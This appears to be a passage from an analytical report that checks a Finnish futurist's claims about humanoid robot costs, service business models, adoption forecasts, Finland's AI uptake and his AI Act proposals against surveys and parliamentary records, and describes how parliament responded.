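The price is now plausible. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000. The hourly figure is harder to reach. A €20,000 robot would have to work 20,000 hours to bring its purchase cost down to €1 an hour, before counting electricity, repairs or supervision. That would take about five years at two shifts a day, five days a week, or nearly ten years on a single shift. The robots that the American company Figure tested at a BMW plant had run for about 1,250 hours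 when Figure retired them in November 2025.

The rough estimate below adds the missing costs. It uses illustrative assumptions that are not Linturi's: each robot draws half a kilowatt, yearly repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price, and one person at €40 an hour looks after ten robots.

| Cost | Euros per robot hour |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase, over 20,000 hours | 1.00 |
| Electricity | 0.05 |
| Repairs | 0.50 |
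| Supervision | 4.00 |
| Total | 5.55 |
| Total per human hour of output, if the robot works at half speed | 11.10 |

An average hour of labour costs a Finnish employer about €40, including contributions. Linturi's estimate of the cost of a robot hour could therefore be too low by a factor of eleven, and robots would still be far cheaper than people. The comparison depends almost entirely on supervision and speed. If one person can watch only two robots, the same calculation gives about €43, slightly more than the cost of an hour of human labour.

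ETN reports no calculation behind the factor of five, and it does not follow from the other numbers. If a robot hour cost €1 and a human hour €40, the ratio would be 40. To cut a firm's labour bill to a fifth, robots at €1 an hour would have to take over about 82% of its working hours at human speed. A low purchase price is not evidence that robots can do that much of the work. Labour is also only part of a manufacturer's costs. If wages make up a quarter of the total, cutting them by four fifths lowers total costs by 20%, which is a large advantage but far less than fivefold.

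People who run small factories tend to see a robot's price as a smaller problem than making it work in their production. Aula Research surveyed 65 firms, mostly with 20–50 employees, for Teknologiateollisuus' *Robotiikkaselvityksen loppuraportti* (2026) ("Final report of the robotics study"). About half said that robots did not fit their present production, and 27% said that robots cost too much. One manager said in an interview that the expensive part is getting the robot installed and running. Another pointed out that a humanoid could do thousands of euros of damage to a press tool by putting a part in slightly crooked. One such accident costs more than months of savings on the robot's hourly price.

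### Goods that the factory never sells

Linturi also expects manufacturers to keep what they make and sell the use of it. His example was Tesla. In the summer of 2025 its first cars had driven themselves from the factory to the customer, and in Austin, Texas, practically standard Teslas were carrying passengers as robotaxis, so the company was selling its cars one ride at a time. (When that service opened, a Tesla employee still rode along in each car.)

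As Linturi said, the idea is old. Xerox charged for copies instead of copiers, and the Finnish lift maker Kone was a pioneer of continuous maintenance. Leasing once made Finland's export figures look better by turning sales of machines into exports of services. He thinks the model will apply more widely once machines can operate themselves. He expects many robots to get their instructions and new skills from a service company, whether for cooking, gardening, home help or guarding.

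This is hard to reconcile with the do-it-yourself economy. A household that uses its own €20,000 robot for ten hours a week gets about 2,500 hours of work from it in five years, which comes to €8 an hour before other costs. A company that runs the same robot for two shifts a day pays €1 an hour. Renting will therefore often be cheaper than owning, and robot rental is a purchased service that counts in GDP and carries VAT. People would pay the company that owns the robots instead of a painter, and the main question for the tax authorities would be where that company pays its taxes.

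People may still choose to own a machine if they want it at home all day or do not want a stranger's cameras in the kitchen. Linturi did not say which arrangement he expects to dominate, though the effect on tax revenue depends on it.

### More robots than people

Linturi based his forecasts on robots that do not need a program for each task. A robot could learn a job by watching videos of people doing it and copying them. It could also send a picture of itself to a cloud service, get back a generated video of itself doing the job, and imitate that. Simulated copies of the robot could get hundreds of years of practice in a few days. In his example, a shop could ask one robot to clear out expired food, stack shelves, help a lost old man and carry a customer's groceries home.

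He gave these dates in September 2025:

- In 2030 the world will have somewhere between 100,000 and a few million humanoid robots.
- In the early 2040s it will have about a billion.
- By 2050 there will probably be more humanoids than people.
- AI and humanoids will do nearly all present jobs better than people before today's newborns have finished school, which also means the early 2040s.

The lower figure for 2030 will probably be reached. Analysts' counts of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, the last full year, range from about 13,000 to 18,000. Even without growth, sales at that rate would bring the total close to 100,000 by the end of 2030. Reaching three million would require shipments to multiply by about 2.6 every year. The range is so wide that the result is likely to fall within it, and Linturi admitted that it is difficult to predict when exponential growth will start. Shipments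 also overstate the number of robot workers, since many have gone to laboratories, schools and shows.

The later forecasts would be much harder to meet. Going from one million robots in 2030 to a billion in 2042 means doubling the number every 14 months. Passing the human population by 2050 would then take more than a billion new robots a year, roughly the number of smartphones the world now makes. At €20,000 each, they would cost over €20 trillion a year, about a fifth of current world output. This could happen if robots build robots and the price falls sharply, but Linturi did not make that argument in the speech. He said that the forecast was not visionary talk, and pointed to China's national targets and American companies' pilot projects. These show that rich and determined organisations are trying, which is good evidence for the 2030 forecast but weak evidence for the 2050 one.

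Finnish manufacturers expect little of this soon. Of the 65 firms in the Teknologiateollisuus survey, 42% already used robots of some kind. In spring 2026, 48% somewhat disagreed and 37% fully disagreed that they would have humanoids in four years. Disagreement was less common, at 72%, among the 19 firms with real trouble finding workers. The managers thought that humanoids still lacked the strength and precision for their work, but few had time to follow the field closely, so their answers are better evidence of demand in Finland than of what robots will be able to do in 2030.

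The forecast about jobs is the vaguest of the four. AI and robots could do a job better than people without replacing them, as Linturi noted when he said that people still play chess. He was also less certain about the pace than his dates suggest. He had not seen anyone describe what the world of AI and robots would be like in 2050, and he put his own optimistic scenario, in which diseases are beaten and robots cook gourmet meals, "25 or perhaps 50 years" away.

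### What the 2025 humanoid report adds on jobs and income

Linturi recommended the co-authored report on humanoid robots to the Netum audience. AI generated its scores and lists of effects, so they are not his own opinions. Björkroth and colleagues reported top scores of 20 points for manufacturing and for automation of work, and 10 for work and income.

The model valued manufacturing at €20–40 billion a year in a country of five million people and assumed that robots could affect 30–50% of that, or €6–20 billion. It cited no source for the percentages, and affecting that much of the sector's value is not the same as adding that much to it. The printed description of the field for automation of work gives its goal as making physical goods from raw materials, which is word for word the goal given for manufacturing. This looks like a copying mistake, and it means that the two scores of 20 are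 not clearly separate findings.

On jobs, the lists include mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, a crisis in pension systems, vocational training that quickly goes out of date, and a "robot-ownership class" that controls most production. They also include lower barriers to entering occupations, more meaningful work and a more equal distribution of income. The negative items all come from the third round of prompting, when the researchers asked for risks and harms, and the positive ones come from the first two. The lists are useful for seeing what might happen, but they don't show how likely it is.

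The shrinking tax base also appears in the report, but this isn't independent support for Linturi, because the model took it from background descriptions that go back to the 2018 report by Linturi and Osmo Kuusi. The model gave the shrinking tax base as one reason for scoring work and income at 10 instead of 20, although the scale measures how large an effect is, not whether it is welcome.

The discussion at the end, which the researchers reviewed and edited, is more cautious than the lists or Linturi's speech a few months later. Björkroth and colleagues expect robots to change the demand for labour within five to ten years, starting in fields such as manufacturing and logistics. They also expect new work in maintaining robots and working alongside them, but call fully replacing human workers with humanoids "still speculative".

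## What does Linturi say Finland should do?

Linturi wants Finland to adopt AI and robots much faster, under rules that leave ordinary people free to use them. He has said more about what is wrong with the country than about what parliament should do. His longest list of policy issues, written with four co-authors, consists mostly of open questions.

### "Then we stopped"

In the Netum speech, Linturi said that Finns in 2000 rightly believed they were ahead of other countries, but that Finland then stopped and has followed others since. His example was virtual worlds, the field of his Virtual Helsinki project. The Metaverse Standards Forum, which works on moving three-dimensional models between platforms, has more than 2,600 member organisations, and he said that few are Finnish.

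The example is weak because Finland produces about 0.3% of the world's output, so its proportional share would be seven or eight members. Finnish productivity growth is better evidence for him, though it slowed around 2008 rather than 2000. It was fast before then and has been very slow since.

Linturi blamed the lack of vision on society and those who commission computer systems, rather than the people who build them. This view suited his audience at an IT supplier's anniversary, but it has some support. Renault notes in the IMF paper on Finland's labour market that public organisations lag behind companies in adopting AI and tend to introduce it in silos.

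### EK, the unions and the wish for a crisis

Linturi was blunter in the industry talk that ETN reported. He called EK, the main confederation of Finnish employers, a sheltered workplace for leading industrialists with an honorary title. He said that EK only lobbies to preserve everything, that the trade unions do the same, and that Finland will therefore preserve things until a crisis comes. "So arrange that crisis for us," he added. He compared the situation with the recession of the 1990s, which in his view forced Finland to reform more boldly.

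The remark was a provocation, but it has an argument behind it. In ordinary years each group can block a change that would hurt it, but in a crisis the arrangement it is defending may collapse anyway, so it has less to gain by blocking reform.

The 1990s recession is a precedent for renewal through crisis, but it was severe. Finnish output fell by more than 10% and unemployment rose from about 3% to over 16%. Nokia led much of the later growth, but it was already making mobile phones in the 1980s, so the recession doesn't fully explain that growth. Finland had another crisis after 2008, and output took about a decade to return to its earlier level. By Linturi's own account, no renewal followed. A crisis may make reform easier, but the ideas and money for reform have to come from elsewhere.

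ETN's article gives no example of a law or agreement that EK or the unions blocked, and at least one large member of EK is lobbying for change. In a paper for the 2027 election, Teknologiateollisuus (2026) asks for a national trial programme in which public bodies and companies test self-driving vehicles, drones and humanoid robots under flexible regulation. It also wants an AI and robotics programme that continues from one government to the next, and new rules on matters such as officials' legal liability so that the public sector can use AI and robots. Teknologiateollisuus is only one association, and some of its members sell automation, so its demands don't show what EK as a whole wants.

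The evidence on the unions is thinner. The three union confederations, SAK, Akava and STTK, all submitted statements for *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), the opinion of parliament's Employment and Equality Committee on the government's scenarios for 2045. The committee does not set out their demands separately. Its own conclusions include retraining, a say for staff in how employers use AI, and limits on surveillance at work. Such conditions could slow a company down, but they would not stop it from buying a robot. Unions can also reasonably ask who will get the money a robot saves, especially if Linturi is right about the amount.

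### Does Finland lag?

Linturi told the Netum audience that Finnish attitudes to AI had clearly been the most negative of the countries studied. He did not name the study. Renault cites a 2024 Eurobarometer, an EU-wide survey, in which a majority of Finns took a positive view of robots and AI at work. Both findings could be correct, because people may distrust AI in general and still like a tool that writes their reports. But the Eurobarometer result makes hostility a poor explanation for slow adoption at work. The survey combined robots and AI in a single question, so it can't show whether Finns feel differently about the two.

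Finnish companies use AI more than most in Europe. According to Renault, 25% of those with at least ten employees used some form of it in 2024, nearly twice the share a year earlier. Use varied a lot by sector and size:

| Group of Finnish companies | Share using AI in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Information and communication | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 50% |
| Real estate | 33% |
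| Manufacturing | 21% |
| 100 or more employees | 60% |
| Fewer than 20 employees | 20% |

These figures cover every kind of AI. Only 13% of companies used it to generate language, which is closer to what Linturi means by generative AI. By 2025, about half of companies with at least ten employees reported using AI, according to a Finnish Institute of Occupational Health survey cited by the Employment and Equality Committee. Some of the increase may come from differences between the surveys, but Finland was still near the top of the EU. The committee adds that European companies are behind those in the United States and China.

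Linturi's complaint that companies hand out AI tools without redesigning the work has better support. The committee found that companies using generative AI most commonly just let individual employees use and experiment with it. Fewer had looked for ways to renew their whole business.

He is also right that Finland has been slow with humanoid robots. ETN's article names Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Hyundai as companies that use them in production, while most of the small Finnish manufacturers in the Teknologiateollisuus survey did not expect to have any within four years. But the trial at BMW was small, and a Finnish factory can buy a robot later, after other companies have paid to find its faults. The case for starting now is that people need time to learn how to fit robots into production. Björkroth and colleagues add that early choices in the robot market could shape development for decades,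 which is a reason to follow the market early and to avoid committing to the wrong supplier.

### Linturi's own demands in 2021

Linturi made his most specific proposals in a written statement to parliament on 13 June 2021, about the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. The draft, he argued, assumed that organisations use AI and citizens are the consumers. In Linturi (2021), *Tekoälyn kansalais-/tukiälynäkökulman huomiointi tekoälyn sääntelyssä* ("Taking account of citizens and supportive AI in AI regulation"), he asked lawmakers to think of citizens who use general AI for their own ends. He called such AI *tukiäly*, or "support intelligence". His main requests were these:

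- **Manipulation:** The draft banned AI that harms people by influencing them subliminally. Linturi wanted narrow definitions of both manipulation and harm. He also wanted an exemption for AI that talks like a person, if users clearly know that it may be manipulative or have chosen that kind of conversation themselves.
- **Disability:** The strict rules for high-risk AI should cover aids for people with impaired sight, hearing or memory only where necessary. Otherwise, he feared, nobody would sell such aids at a price these people could afford.
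- **Recognising people:** Objects should be able to recognise their authorised users, and a self-driving car should be allowed to classify pedestrians so that it can expect a child to run into the road.
- **Appearance on video:** People should be able to correct their gaze or look more alert without telling the other side. Linturi compared this to a prosthesis, which is a private matter. He was already giving some talks through an artificial double that looked into the camera while he read from paper.
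- **Small languages:** The EU should promote standard interfaces that let people use AI in languages such as Finnish, which has too little text to train a large model properly.

His hardest case was whether an AI has harmfully manipulated someone who asks it for encouragement to go mountaineering and then has an accident. A broad ban on manipulation could make the supplier liable for encouragement the user asked for, while the publisher of a book that glorifies climbing faces no such risk.

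A weakness of the exemption he proposed is that knowing a chatbot may be manipulative doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it. According to *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), experts told the Committee for the Future that even short conversations with chatbots can get voters to switch candidates, especially if the bot is polite. Linturi's argument is strongest when users set the AI's aims themselves, and much weaker when a company or a campaign has set them.

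The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 partly matches what he asked for. Its ban on manipulation requires significant harm, its high-risk category excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity, and its duty to mark AI-generated content has an exception for standard editing. Many others lobbied on the same points, so the match is not evidence that his statement had any influence.

The statement also gives some support to his later story about GPT-3. In June 2021 he was already describing an experiment for the Committee for the Future in which GPT-3 answered questions as a nature activist or an industrialist, depending on what the user wanted. He also already held the view behind his later comparison with accountants. He wrote that an AI's explanation of a decision is at best like a person's, which is often invented afterwards, so we should supervise AI the way we supervise people.

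### Questions from five authors

Although the 2025 report on humanoid robots covers much more of the economy, Björkroth and colleagues demand much less in it. They mostly describe what policymakers "may need" to consider. They focused on harms because policy usually deals with those, and drew on the AI-generated lists of effects.

| Subject | What might happen | What parliament may need to consider |
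| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Robots replace people in some jobs and create others, such as maintenance | Whether present support for changing jobs is adequate |
| Income and ownership | Wealth gathers among those who own or operate robots | How to keep a broad share of people taking part in the economy |
| Social security | More people need benefits while contributions from wages fall | More fundamental reform |
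| Education | Jobs require new skills more often | Continuous learning and new kinds of qualification |
| Competition | A few companies become gatekeepers, and customers can't easily leave them | Whether competition law covers this kind of power |
| Regions | Areas that depend on easily automated industries suffer most | A different approach to regional policy |

The authors don't choose between remedies. A tax on robots, a basic income and a public fund that owns shares in robot companies would all fit what they write about income, though their costs and beneficiaries would differ. The list can help a committee plan its hearings, but not draft a law. It also doesn't prove that Linturi supports any of these measures.

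### A ruler who needs nobody

Linturi told the Netum audience that the biggest challenge is probably the division of power, and with it the division of welfare. A dictator today needs people to work in the factories, run the administration and serve in the army. Those people can strike, work slowly or refuse to shoot, so the dictator has to keep enough of them content. Once robots can do all three jobs, people lose this power over their ruler and have to rely on goodwill for their share of what the robots produce. Linturi added that democracies slip into dictatorship "awkwardly easily".

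This is a good account of why a dictatorship with robots would be hard to remove. It is less clear how a democracy would turn into one. Oil is a partial comparison, since a ruler with oil revenue needs fewer taxpayers, and political scientists have long argued over whether that harms democracy. Norway found oil and remained democratic, which suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a great deal.

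The ruler would still depend on the people who build, repair and update the robots. Linturi touched on this when he imagined hundreds of millions of humanoids in daily life, all with eyes, ears and a data connection, and advised his listeners to consider whom the robots will be loyal to after the next update. On that view, whoever controls the software holds the power, and that may be a foreign company. Björkroth and colleagues ask what Europe would do if robots from elsewhere followed values that Europeans could not inspect or change.

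Linturi told his audience that they didn't have to believe in the dictatorship, at least not within 25 years. In the hopeful picture he ended with, people mine asteroids, cities grow their own food and every child gets the best private teaching. Crime has ended because robots refuse orders that would harm people or nature. Such robots would also be useless to a dictator, but Linturi did not say who would write that rule or stop others from removing it. In his 2021 statement, he asked for AI that takes on whatever attitude its user wants, whereas these robots would overrule their users. A society could want both, but it would have to decide when a robot should refuse.

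*Elämän tarkoitus ja tekoäly*, which Linturi wrote with Kari Angeria, is about life in such a world. Linturi said they wrote it slowly, to work out their own view. Each chapter opens with a story, and the characters include the hero-king Gilgamesh, a samurai, a concentration camp prisoner and a present-day single mother. These characters suggest that the question of how to find a purpose is older than AI, since some of them had to find one when they had very little control over their lives.

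Linturi himself answered with his point about chess players and with the speech itself, which he had written although an AI might have written a better one. That is a fair reply to the fear that nothing will be worth doing, but it doesn't help with income, because very few people make a living from chess.

### What parliament did with it

The Committee for the Future published the robot report in early summer 2025 and used it the next spring in its report on the government's scenarios. The committee repeated the forecast that robots able to talk and learn would begin to spread beyond manufacturing within five to ten years. It expected unprecedented growth in productivity, risks to social peace and a new divide between those who gain from technology and those who miss out. This is close to Linturi's view, but the committee had commissioned the robot report, so its agreement is not independent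 confirmation. Maria Höyssä, who co-wrote the robot report, is also listed as the committee's permanent expert in *Pöytäkirja TuVP 14/2026 vp* (2026), the minutes of a meeting in March 2026. The committee did not list Linturi among the experts it heard.

In discussing jobs, the committee spent more time on young people than on robots. An expert said that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in the United States, and thought Finland might have avoided a similar fall because its companies were slower to adopt AI. If so, the slow adoption that Linturi criticises has given young Finns some extra time. The expert recommended teaching students to direct AI and check its work, and creating new ways to learn on the job. The committee also discussed whether wages might fall behind productivity for a long period, as they did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.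 In March, the Youth Parliament, a forum for school pupils, gave the committee its views on humanoid robots.

The full parliament debated the committee's report on 27 May 2026. According to *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), the committee's chair, Anna Kontula, called preparing for AI necessary and urgent. She also asked for a society that uses crises to learn and renew itself, a milder version of Linturi's point about the 1990s. Her summary of the committee's resolutions included preparing for the changes AI brings, but no measure on who should own robots or how to share the income from them. Eeva-Johanna Eloranta, a Social Democrat, came closest to Linturi's main worry when she asked who controls data and who owns the algorithms. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo discussed the timing of future government reports and a proposed law on responsibility to later generations, but did not mention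 AI.
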